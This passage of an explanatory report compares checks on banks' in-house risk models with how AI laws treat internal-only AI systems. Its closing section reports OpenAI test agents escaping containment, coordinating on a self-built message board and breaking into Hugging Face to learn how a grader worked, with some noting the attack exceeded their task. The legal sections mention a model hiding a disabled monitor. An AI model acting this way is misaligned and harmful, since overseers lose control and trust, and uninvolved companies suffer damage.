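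In *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reconstructed what happened from the bank's emails, recorded calls and internal reports. The portfolio's face value, net of opposite positions, grew from $4 billion to $51 billion in 2011 and reached $157 billion by the end of March 2012. Other traders noticed and nicknamed one of the unit's traders the "London whale".

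#### The new risk model

Banks commonly measure trading risk with value at risk, or VaR. A one-day VaR of $100 million at 99% confidence means the bank expects to lose more than $100 million on only one trading day in a hundred. JPMorgan set one VaR limit for the whole bank and another for its Chief Investment Office (CIO).

In January 2012 the CIO exceeded its own VaR limit and pushed the whole bank over its limit of $125 million. Senior managers temporarily raised the bank's limit while the CIO brought in a new VaR model that its own staff had developed. When the model took effect at the end of the month, the CIO's VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million. The positions were no safer, but traders used the extra room under the limit to add to them.

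An internal JPMorgan task force reported in January 2013 that the model ran on a series of spreadsheets into which someone copied data by hand. One formula, meant to measure how much a rate had changed, mistakenly divided the difference between the old and new values by their sum instead of their average. If a rate rose from 100 to 110, the formula would give a change of 4.8% (10 divided by 210) instead of 9.5% (10 divided by 105). The mistake made the market look half as volatile as it was, at least for the data that passed through that formula.

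The bank did have a separate group to review models, and that group approved this one. The task force found that the CIO had pressed for a quick decision because of the broken limits, and that this pressure may have made the reviewers more willing to overlook the flaws. The reviewers asked the CIO to automate the spreadsheets, but the CIO never finished the work. In May the bank returned to the old model and restated the unit's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

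The bank also had warnings from measures other than VaR. The Senate investigators counted more than 330 breaches of the CIO's risk limits and warning levels in the first four months of 2012, across five measures. Managers mostly responded by raising a limit or questioning the measure. In February, another of the bank's models estimated that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year, very close to its actual loss. One of the CIO's risk officers dismissed the estimate as "garbage".

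#### What the supervisor did not know

JPMorgan did not tell the OCC that the portfolio had grown more than tenfold in 2011 and tripled in early 2012. Its routine reports to the OCC left out figures that would have revealed the portfolio's size and losses. At a meeting in late January, the head of the CIO told examiners that the bank planned to shrink the portfolio. When examiners asked questions after April press reports about the trades, the bank gave them general assurances.

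The losses were also hard to see. These derivatives had no single market price, only a range between what buyers offered and what sellers asked, and traders normally valued them near the middle. From January, the CIO's traders began valuing them closer to whichever end of the range made their losses look smaller. By the investigators' count, this hid more than $660 million of losses.

The OCC had received notice that the CIO had broken its VaR limits and that a new model was coming, but it didn't ask why the VaR figure had halved. It also failed to notice that some expected reports had not arrived. Although it had full legal powers and staff in the building, it still relied on the bank to say which units deserved attention.

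JPMorgan's shareholders bore the loss. Depositors and taxpayers lost nothing, because the bank began the year with more than $180 billion of equity and made a record profit of about $21 billion despite the trades. Its size protected them as well as its prudence, since the same loss would have destroyed most American banks. In September 2013 JPMorgan agreed to pay about $920 million to four US and British regulators.

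### Checks on models that banks build for themselves

A bank's risk model is a clear example of self-supply, and supervisors have attached duties to its use.

For fifteen years the main US text on model risk was SR 11-7, guidance that the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued in April 2011. Under it, each bank was expected to keep an inventory of all its models, including those in development and those recently retired. Before the bank relied on a model, people who had not built it and did not stand to gain from its use were to validate it, and they were to keep checking it afterwards. Validation consisted of examining the theory and data behind the model, monitoring whether it was still suitable as conditions changed, and comparing its predictions with what happened.

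SR 11-7 called its leading principle "effective challenge", meaning criticism by informed and objective people who could get the model changed. That required the right incentives, enough expertise and enough standing in the bank. JPMorgan's reviewers approved the CIO's model nine months after the guidance took effect. They were a separate group and saw the problem with the spreadsheets, but they seem mainly to have lacked the standing to hold up a unit that wanted its new number by the end of the month.

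RiskTemplate's *SR 11-7 Just Got Replaced After 15 Years* (2026) reports that although SR 11-7 did not apply to insurers, asset managers and financial technology firms, they also adopted it because nothing else was as concrete.

#### The 2026 replacement

On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation withdrew SR 11-7 and issued new guidance. In its covering letter, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the Federal Reserve said it wanted banks to fit their controls to the risk of each model and the size of the bank. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They kept validation, monitoring, clear responsibilities and independent challenge, according to RegAlert's *Interagency Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

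Two changes weaken the guidance. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) states that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that examiners will not criticise a bank for departing from it. SR 11-7 was also guidance, but examiners had used it as a standard for judging banks. The agencies also excluded generative and agentic AI, which they called "novel and rapidly evolving", and promised to ask for public comment on how banks use them. The guidance therefore covers a bank's old credit-scoring formula but may not cover an AI agent that helps make the same lending decision.

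Other officials moved to fill the gap within months. A group representing state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions and risk tiers for examiners to use when they inspect a bank's AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). State attorneys general asked Congress to act (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*). Later in the year, the OCC (2026) gave its own examiners a framework for "Super Intelligence", the federal government's new name for AI. The framework covers banks' everyday uses of AI, such as credit decisions and fraud detection, and includes sections on extending model risk management and on independent challenge. Much of what the agencies had left out in April came back as instructions to examiners. In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*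 (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported that banking regulators were stepping up their efforts to contain AI risks.

### The Basel backtest

Supervisors have a simple numerical check for one kind of model. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, lets banks use approved models to calculate how much capital they must hold against trading losses. This gives banks a reason to want low numbers, so the committee also requires a backtest, which compares the model's past predictions with what happened.

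The bank counts the days in the last 250 trading days, about a year, on which it lost more than its one-day VaR at 99% confidence. An accurate model should produce 250 × 0.01 = 2.5 breaches on average. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* sorts the results into green (zero to four breaches), amber (five to nine) and red (ten or more) zones. The amber zone was formerly called yellow, and the Central Bank of Bahrain's *CA-9.6 Backtesting* still uses the older name.

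The bank's required capital is roughly the model's estimate of its risk times a multiplier that depends on the zone. The multiplier is 1.50 in the green zone and 1.70 at five breaches, then rises in steps to 1.92 at nine and 2.00 at ten or more. A bank with a $100 million estimate therefore needs about $150 million of capital with four breaches and $200 million with ten. Under the older rules, according to AcadiFi's *How does VaR backtesting work under Basel*, the multiplier went from 3.0 to 4.0, which is also an increase of a third.

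The committee used three zones because no single cut-off works well. Breaches are partly a matter of luck, so a good model can have a bad year and a poor one a good year. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* gives the probabilities, and the chance of landing in each zone follows from them:

| Days the model really covers | Expected breaches in 250 days | Green | Amber | Red |
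|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (accurate) | 2.5 | 89.2% | 10.8% | Under 0.1% |
| 98% | 5 | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 7.5 | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 95% | 12.5 | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A red result is strong evidence of a bad model, since an accurate model almost never produces one. A green result is weaker evidence of a good model, because a model that covers only 98% of days, and so has twice as many breaches as it should, still has a 44% chance of a green result.

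The higher multiplier is also a mild penalty for badly understating risk. Suppose a bank's true risk is $100 million, so it would need $150 million of capital with an accurate model. If its model halves the estimate to $50 million, the bank needs only $75 million while it stays in the green zone. If daily results follow a normal distribution, halving the VaR leads to about 30 breaches a year, enough to put the bank in the red zone. But even there it needs only 2.00 × $50 million = $100 million, which is still less than it would need with an accurate model. The main deterrent is the supervisor's power to forbid the model and make the bank use a standard formula, which usually requires more capital.

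The current Basel standard automatically applies this sanction to individual trading desks. A desk must use the standard formula if it has more than 12 breaches in a year at 99% confidence, or if its risk model produces daily profits and losses that differ too much from those calculated with the bank's full pricing models.

The CIO's trades show two weaknesses in backtesting that no choice of zones can fix. A backtest needs months of results, and most of the portfolio's losses came within months of the change of model. It also needs accurate daily loss figures, and the traders were understating their losses. Because a backtest compares predicted losses with reported ones, a unit that can influence both can pass it.

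### Do banks understate their own risks?

The CIO could have been an exception. Three groups of economists have tested whether banks in general produce lower estimates when doing so saves them capital. Bias is hard to separate from honest error, and each group found a different benchmark for doing it.

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, by Behn, Haselmann and Vig, compares German banks' predictions of loan defaults with actual defaults. After 2007, the banks could use their own models to set the capital for their loans. They moved their loans to the new system in stages, so for a time the same bank had some loans under its own models and others under fixed rules. The banks underestimated default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points, or 5 to 10 defaults for every 1,000 loans. Loans made under the banks' own models defaulted more often than loans under the fixed rules but required less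 capital.

Honest mistakes could explain part of this, since models built on data from good years would have failed to predict the financial crisis. But the banks also charged higher interest on the loans whose risk they reported as low. This suggests they knew about the risk when they set interest rates and left some of it out of their reports to the supervisor.

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk*, used the same breaches that the Basel backtest counts. When a bank's equity fell, it had more breaches in the following quarter, so its VaR had become too low just as extra capital became harder to find. The effect was stronger in banks with large trading operations and during stress across the financial system. A sudden rise in volatility might produce the same pattern, because it causes both losses and breaches. Begley and colleagues therefore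 also compared banks on either side of a step in the Basel penalties, where the benefit of understating risk changes abruptly, and found more understatement where the benefit was larger.

*Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, by Plosser and Santos, offers the cleanest comparison. Several US banks often share one large loan, and each estimates the chance that the borrower will default, so their estimates should be similar on average. Banks with less capital gave systematically lower estimates, by up to one percentage point across a whole portfolio. Their estimates also predicted the interest they charged less well. The comparison doesn't show which bank was right about a particular borrower, but errors of judgement alone would not correlate with a bank's need for capital.

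All of these banks had supervisors, and most of the models had been through some form of validation and approval, so the bias is what remained after those checks. Researchers could find it only because they could compare the models' estimates with outside evidence, whether defaults, trading losses or another bank's assessment of the same borrower.

The Basel Committee responded to doubts about banks' models by limiting how much a bank can gain from them. Under an "output floor" agreed in 2017, a bank must count its total risk as at least 72.5% of what the standard formulas give, even if its own models give less. If the formulas give 100 and the bank's models give 60, the bank must use 72.5. The floor works even when nobody can prove that a model is biased, but it requires a standard formula that the bank did not write.

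## Which AI laws reach a system that is never released?

Bank supervisors can attach duties to an in-house model because they already supervise the bank. Nobody licenses frontier labs, so an AI law must itself specify what brings an internal system under its rules. California's law and New York's, which takes effect in January 2027, both explicitly mention internal use. The EU's AI Act probably covers some internal-only systems, but there are serious arguments against that reading. The US Congress has considered bills but passed no comparable law, and China's rules on generative AI don't cover internal use.

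Kwon and Casper compared the EU AI Act, the two state laws and a federal bill, and found three gaps. The laws are often unclear about whether they cover internal use. They require assessments at fixed points, although internal systems change constantly. Regulators also lack information about which internal systems exist and what they can do.

A hypothetical example shows how large these gaps are. Suppose a lab with revenue of $2 billion a year has its headquarters in San Francisco and smaller offices in New York and Dublin. It trains a general-purpose model from scratch, using 2 × 10^26 operations (individual calculations). From 1 February to 30 June 2027, staff in all three offices use the model to write code and launch training runs for the lab's next commercial model. The lab then retires it without releasing it.

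### California's SB 53

California passed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts to train such a model, so the law covers the example lab before the model is finished.

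Under SB 53, to "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new model, and a large developer must also include summaries of its risk assessments. The example lab never deploys its model, so it does not have to publish this report. Letting an outside evaluator test the model would not trigger the requirement, because access mainly for developing or evaluating a model does not count as deployment.

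Other duties do cover internal use, but only for "large" frontier developers, whose revenue (including that of their affiliates) exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. Three of the ten topics in the framework concern unreleased models:

- reviewing risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally"
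- protecting the weights of unreleased models from theft and tampering
- managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the developer's oversight.

A large developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Summaries are due every three months by default, but the developer can choose another "reasonable schedule" if it tells the office in writing.

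SB 53 doesn't define "extensively". Five months of daily use by staff in three offices would surely qualify, but it is less clear whether two weeks of use by ten researchers would. Kwon and Casper note that the test could depend on how long staff use the model, how much they use it or how far they rely on its output. The ambiguity has a limited effect because the word occurs only in the rule about reviewing assessments before a decision. The duties to manage the risks of internal use and to send summaries apply to internal use of any extent.

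A more serious weakness is that the developer controls its own assessments. The law requires a framework describing the developer's approach and a summary of "any" assessment the developer makes, so a lab that promises little in its framework will have little to summarise. A large developer that breaks its own framework, misses a required report or makes a materially false statement faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2026). That maximum is 0.05% of the example lab's annual revenue.

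The definition of catastrophic risk is also narrow. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. Speeding up AI research, one of the main uses of internal-only systems, is not on this list, so a lab has to consider it only as a possible cause of a listed event.

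The revenue threshold means that sales can again determine which duties a lab has. A lab that sells nothing can stay below $500 million however capable its internal models are, unless an affiliate's revenue puts it over. Below the threshold, it would not owe California a framework or summaries. Safe Superintelligence, which plans no product before superintelligence, would seem to be in this position as long as it keeps to that plan.

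Frontier developers of any size must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it and state whether it involved internal use. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Most of the listed incidents count only if someone has been harmed. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. Such deception counts if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk is materially higher.

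Suppose the example lab's model switches off a monitoring script in April and hides the change. The lab must report this if it concludes that catastrophic risk has materially increased. If the model instead breaks into another company's network, does modest damage, injures nobody and doesn't try to deceive the lab, the lab probably doesn't have to report it.

The incident reports and the summaries of internal risk are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised annual report on incidents, but SB 53 does not require a similar report on internal use.

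### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She thought the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. They bring the act closer to California's law, and the final version takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

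New York's act uses the same thresholds as California's, 10^26 operations and $500 million. Kwon and Casper examined the act before Hochul signed the amendments and found its duties on internal use nearly identical to California's, including the quarterly summaries and the undefined word "extensively". The example lab would therefore have much the same duties in New York as in California.

The main addition is that large frontier developers must register with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The office opened its online portal on 10 November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), and companies have until 1 January to register. Kwon and Casper add that companies must renew their registration every two years.

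New York also gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, instead of 15 days. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) puts the maximum fine at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the act in November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

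The Department of Financial Services has broad power to make rules under the act, so it may be able to define "extensively" itself. In California, SB 53 requires a state department to recommend updates each year to three definitions, but "extensively" is not one of them.

New York's act covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state. The example lab's model meets this condition because staff in New York use it. A lab that kept a model and all its users outside the state could argue that the act did not cover that model.

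Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which takes effect in 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three states' laws and describes them all as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act doesn't explicitly mention internal deployment. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that companies still can't assume that systems they keep in-house fall outside the Act's scope. The question had become more pressing that summer, when an internal-only OpenAI model took part in a break-in at another company.

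*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, gives the fullest analysis. It examines the arguments on both sides and concludes that the Act covers most internal deployment. The Act has separate rules for AI systems and for general-purpose AI models (models able to do a wide range of tasks), and the case for coverage is much easier to make for systems than for models.

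#### Four routes for systems

The most direct of Pistillo's four routes is through "putting into service", which the Act defines to include supplying a system "for own use in the Union". EU machinery law covers own use in a similar way. The example lab seems to put a system into service when it gives its Dublin staff a coding agent built on the new model. The Act also applies to "deployers" located in the EU, meaning those who use an AI system under their own authority, and the Dublin office is one.

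The lab could cut off Dublin's access, but the Act also applies to providers outside the EU if a system's output "is used in the Union". If the model wrote code in San Francisco and the lab sent that code to engineers in Dublin, the Act would probably still apply to the lab. The law firm Slaughter and May discusses this clause in *The EU AI Act* (2026). EU legislators included it partly to stop companies from avoiding the Act by processing EU data abroad. Commission guidance on the Act's transparency rules suggests that incidental or unforeseeable use in the EU should not be enough on its own to bring a provider within scope, but a lab would struggle to argue that the use of code it sent to its own office was incidental.

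Pistillo's remaining argument is the weakest. It depends on reading "placing on the market" so broadly that a company can place a system on the market by using it in its own business. Pistillo concedes that this reading strains the ordinary meaning of the words and leaves almost no difference between placing a system on the market and putting it into service.

Even if all four routes succeed, the Act requires very little of the lab for the system. Its main duties for systems concern prohibited practices, high-risk uses, and systems that interact with people or generate content. When the European Commission prepared the Act, it estimated that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements. The standalone high-risk uses fall in eight areas, such as biometrics, education and law enforcement, and a coding agent for a lab's own engineers does not obviously belong in any of them. The duties to assess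 and reduce "systemic risk", which matter most here, apply to models rather than systems.

#### Is an internal model on the market?

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has the capabilities that create systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The example lab used 20 times as many. But the duties for models depend on "placing on the market". The Act refers to putting systems into service but never models, which suggests that legislators meant not to regulate unreleased models. Its definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market.

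Pistillo's main reply relies on Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles. Under this recital, if a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market. A model can't write to a codebase or launch a training run without tools and permissions, so in practice it is always part of a system. Kwon and Casper accept this argument. Pistillo adds that otherwise the Act would perversely cover internal systems built on narrow models but not those built on the most capable ones.

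The same recital says the duties for models do not apply when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. Similarly, the European Commission's published answers to common questions treat internal use as placing a model on the market "at least if" it is essential for a product or service on the EU market or affects the rights of people in the EU.

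The result for the example lab therefore depends on the meaning of "essential". The lab could argue that its engineers would have built the next commercial model anyway, only more slowly, so the internal model was useful but not essential. A regulator could answer that the internal model did much of the work of making a product for sale, as a machine does in a factory. The regulator's case would be stronger if the internal model had generated training data that the commercial model needed.

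The regulator seems to have the better argument if the lab relied on the internal model throughout and sells the result in Europe. The argument is much weaker against a lab that sells nothing, because it has no product or service to which the internal model could be essential. Such a lab would come within the rules mainly by affecting people's rights, for example by running the model on their personal data.

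Opponents of coverage can also question how much weight a recital carries. EU courts use recitals to interpret a law but do not let them override its articles. Pistillo uses this principle against Recital 109, which could otherwise widen the exemption for research. A lab could use the same principle against Recital 97 by arguing that a recital can't extend the rules to models that the articles leave out. Pistillo's best answer is that Recital 97 only explains what "placed on the market" means. The Commission's position supports coverage, although its guidance does not bind the courts.

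This may not matter for many internal models, because the Commission treats every version that a provider develops from the same large pre-training run, the first and usually largest stage of training, as one model. Once a lab has released one version, an internal version with extra training or fewer safeguards is arguably part of a model that is already on the market. The question is harder for a model with its own pre-training run, like the one in the example.

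#### The research exceptions

Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act exempts AI that a company develops and uses "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". A lab might argue that building better models is scientific research. The Act does not define the term, but Recital 25 contrasts it with "product-oriented" research and adds that other AI systems used for research and development remain covered by the Act.

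Pistillo looks to REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, for the boundary between scientific research and product development. REACH also favours scientific research, which it defines as work under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. Improving a production process counts as product development, even in a pilot plant. By analogy, an experiment on a small model to learn how it works would be scientific research, but training the next commercial model would not.

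A recital in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, by contrast, calls for a broad reading of scientific research that includes technological development and privately funded work. Even under that reading, a lab would struggle to show that research was the *sole* purpose of a general-purpose model that its staff also used for ordinary engineering. The answer is less clear for a system built only for research on top of a general-purpose model, and Pistillo leaves that question open.

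Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before an AI system or model goes on the market or into service. The example lab could argue that all five months were development, since it never released the model. But Pistillo argues, as do Kwon and Casper, that the exemption ends when internal use begins. On their view, the lab's work on its next commercial model may still be exempt development, but the internal model that does this work is already in service.

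#### The Code of Practice and enforcement

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary and sets out how model providers can meet their duties. Signatories agree to assess systemic risk throughout a model's life, including before release, and to continue developing or using a model only if they judge the risk acceptable, by criteria they largely define themselves. Unlike California's law, the Code lists the ability to automate AI R&D as a source of risk in its own right.

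Signatories must submit a detailed Model Report to the EU's AI Office when they place a model on the market. Kwon and Casper conclude that for internal-only systems the office would mostly see a general description of the company's safety processes. This is hard to reconcile with their view that building a model into a working internal system already places it on the market. If it does, the company should have to submit a Model Report as well.

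The AI Office might also learn about an internal model indirectly, because the report on a released model must outline how the company plans to develop that model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI models.

Slaughter and May warn that signing the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance. This has mattered more since 2 August 2026, when the Act's enforcement powers took effect. The Commission can now demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and require safeguards. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the example lab, 3% is $60 million, or 60 times California's maximum for a single violation. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn or recalled, but these measures have little effect on a model that was never released.

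### Federal bills in the United States

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, the proposal mentioned earlier, was introduced in Congress in September 2025. Its main sanction is a ban on release. The Act would have the Department of Energy evaluate advanced AI for dangers such as "scheming behavior" and loss of control. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request.

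The bill covers anyone who develops advanced AI "for use in interstate or foreign commerce". The example lab's internal model helps make a commercial one, so the lab would probably have to take part. But Kwon and Casper point out that the bill defines "deploy" as giving access outside the developer's custody, so the ban on deployment would not affect a lab that refused to take part and kept its system in-house.

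Members of Congress have proposed broader laws since then. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would override some state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would also require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). These audits could cover the companies' internal systems if the auditors' instructions were broad enough.

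Senate negotiators have a different draft that would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. These drafts are among dozens of AI bills before Congress, Bullis (2026) reports in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*.

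Overriding state law could leave internal use with less oversight than it has now. If Congress replaced the California and New York laws with a power to block releases, no lab would have to send a regulator quarterly summaries about models that were never up for release. Such a gap can last for years, as it did when Congress took more than four years to act after the *Gobeille* ruling on Vermont's health database. Until Congress passes a law, federal oversight of internal use depends largely on voluntary commitments such as the White House Accord.

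### China's generative AI rules

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 2 explicitly excludes companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public there. A Chinese lab that used a model as the example lab does would have no obligations under these measures, although general laws on data and cybersecurity would still apply.

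### What the example lab would owe

The table assumes that the lab has signed the EU's Code of Practice and that no other exemption applies.

| Law | What the lab owes | To whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Safety framework that covers internal use | The public | Reviewed yearly, with material changes published within 30 days |
| | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Every three months by default |
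| | Report of any critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services (another authority if danger is imminent) | Within 15 days (24 hours if danger is imminent) |
| New York RAISE Act | Registration | Department of Financial Services | By 1 January 2027, then every two years |
| | Framework and summaries similar to California's | The public and the department | Summaries every quarter |
| | Report of any critical safety incident | The department | Within 72 hours |
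| EU AI Act, if the model counts as on the market | Notice that the model exceeds 10^25 operations | European Commission | Within two weeks of knowing that it will |
| | Risk assessment, Model Report and reports of serious incidents | AI Office | Over the model's whole life |
| EU AI Act, if the "purely internal" exception applies | Nothing for the model | – | – |
| US federal bill (not law) | Code, training data and weights | Department of Energy | On request |
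| China's 2023 measures | Nothing | – | – |

None of the AI laws in force requires a lab to get approval before its staff start using a model. In Vermont, by contrast, even a small captive insurer, which is a company set up to insure its owner, needs a licence and an approved plan before it can provide any coverage.

### Assessing a system that keeps changing

The US state laws mainly require reporting on a regular schedule. California also requires large developers to explain when they would consider a model "substantially modified", but that definition only affects when they must issue a new transparency report, and they must issue those reports only for models they deploy. For a model that stays in-house, the main scheduled reporting requirement is the regular summary.

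Three months is a long time between reports at the current pace of AI development. Anthropic's internal models were about two months ahead of its public ones, according to the earlier estimate. If a lab used each new model internally for exactly two months before release and reported every three months, about a third of its models would start and finish that period between two reports. The regulator would read about the risks of using those models internally only after they had been released.

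The EU's Code of Practice requires a signatory to update its Model Report when it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that its earlier case for the model's safety no longer holds, for instance because the model's capabilities have changed materially with new tools or more computing power to run on. This trigger suits a changing system better than a fixed date does, but the company decides which changes are material.

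Suppose the example lab assesses its model on 1 February and treats a gain of 10 points on an internal test as material. Retraining and new tools then add 4 points a month. If the lab compares each month's version with the previous month's, no change counts as material, even though the model has gained 20 points by the end of June. If it compares each version with the one it last assessed, it must reassess after three months, when the gain reaches 12 points. A regulator could close much of this gap by specifying which comparison to use.

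### The information circle

Regulators normally establish that a law covers a company, then demand information, then check whether the company complies. Kwon and Casper argue that this sequence doesn't work for internal systems. Whether a law covers a system can depend on how much computing power went into its training, what it can do and how staff use it. Only the company knows these facts, and the regulator can't compel disclosure until it has shown that the law applies.

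The federal bill is especially vulnerable to this problem. It would let officials demand a model's weights, which none of the state laws allow, but they could use that power only if they already knew which lab to ask.

This circularity probably matters less for today's leading labs than this suggests. Few companies can afford to train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and most of those that can are well known. New York's register will also give its regulator a list of large developers. The circularity matters more for a new or secretive company, particularly in California, which has no register and relies on developers to come forward.

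It is harder to find out which systems a known lab is running. New York registers developers but not their models. The EU's two-week notice would reveal more, because it applies to each model and can fall due before training ends. But the duty applies only to a model's "provider", which the Act defines as a company that places the model on the market, so a lab that never planned a release could claim it had nothing to notify. Legal power is also not enough if officials don't know what to ask about, as JPMorgan's examiners found in 2012.

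California and New York will receive information without having to ask, but only as summaries. Kwon and Casper found nothing in either law that would let officials check a summary against the underlying test results. False statements carry penalties, but someone has to discover them first, and for an internal-only system that person is likely to be an employee.

SB 53 protects whistleblowers whose jobs involve assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company, with monthly updates on its response. Kwon and Casper found no equivalent in New York's act. SB 53's protections do not extend to an engineer who works with the model all day but has no safety role, even though that engineer may be the first to notice that a summary is wrong.

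## Do the risks of internal-only AI stay inside the lab?

The case for exempting self-supply assumes that what a firm makes for its own use harms nobody outside the firm. An internal-only AI system could cause such harm in four ways. Its agents could act on other people's computers, someone could steal the model, its flaws could carry over into later public models, or it could give the people who control it unusual speed and power. Agents have already broken into other companies. The evidence on the other three is weaker, and the case for some of the worst outcomes rests on argument alone.

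### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software weaknesses. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and meant to keep the agents off the internet.

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents escaped, ran their own code on 41 of the server workers that process data for Hugging Face's users, and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours they went from controlling one worker to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. Along the way they stored files in a stranger's account at another company that OpenAI does not name, and took over an application that a customer was running on the cloud service Modal.

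An "internal-only research model" did most of this. It was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, a public OpenAI model. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never intended to release it. Only a few staff used it, for research. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, without the safeguards that customers get.

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). OpenAI had meant to isolate every agent from the others, but the researchers counted roughly 1,200 that had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board the agents had built themselves. About 700 of these 1,200 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

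Many of these agents had unintentionally been given impossible tasks, and they looked for ways to get a passing score anyway. They had worked out how to produce the right answers, but in their written reasoning they assumed that the automatic grader would also check their methods. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the grader worked. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never built a check on the agents' methods. Some agents noted that the attack was outside their assigned task but joined in anyway.

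OpenAI's own chronology includes several earlier warnings:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet without permission. An internal team notices at around this time. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert about agents in the cybersecurity test. On-call staff see no need to stop it. |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken administrator control of an internal software service, and shut it down. |
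| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume. |
| 8 July | Agents in the test reach the internet. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a security incident. |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the incident affected OpenAI's data. |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems starts an investigation. |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the break-in and tells Hugging Face. |
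| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the incident to the public. |

Hugging Face found the break-in first, and OpenAI was worried about its own data when it got in touch. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, it could have acted sooner on some early signals. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* adds that the EU's reporting rules may not cover the model that carried out most of the break-in.

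OpenAI reported no effect on its products or its customers' data, but much of the damage fell on companies that had no part in the test. OpenAI could probably have paid for damage of this size, so limited assets don't explain the break-in. The company had good reason to prevent it but misjudged the danger.

### The events of 19 July

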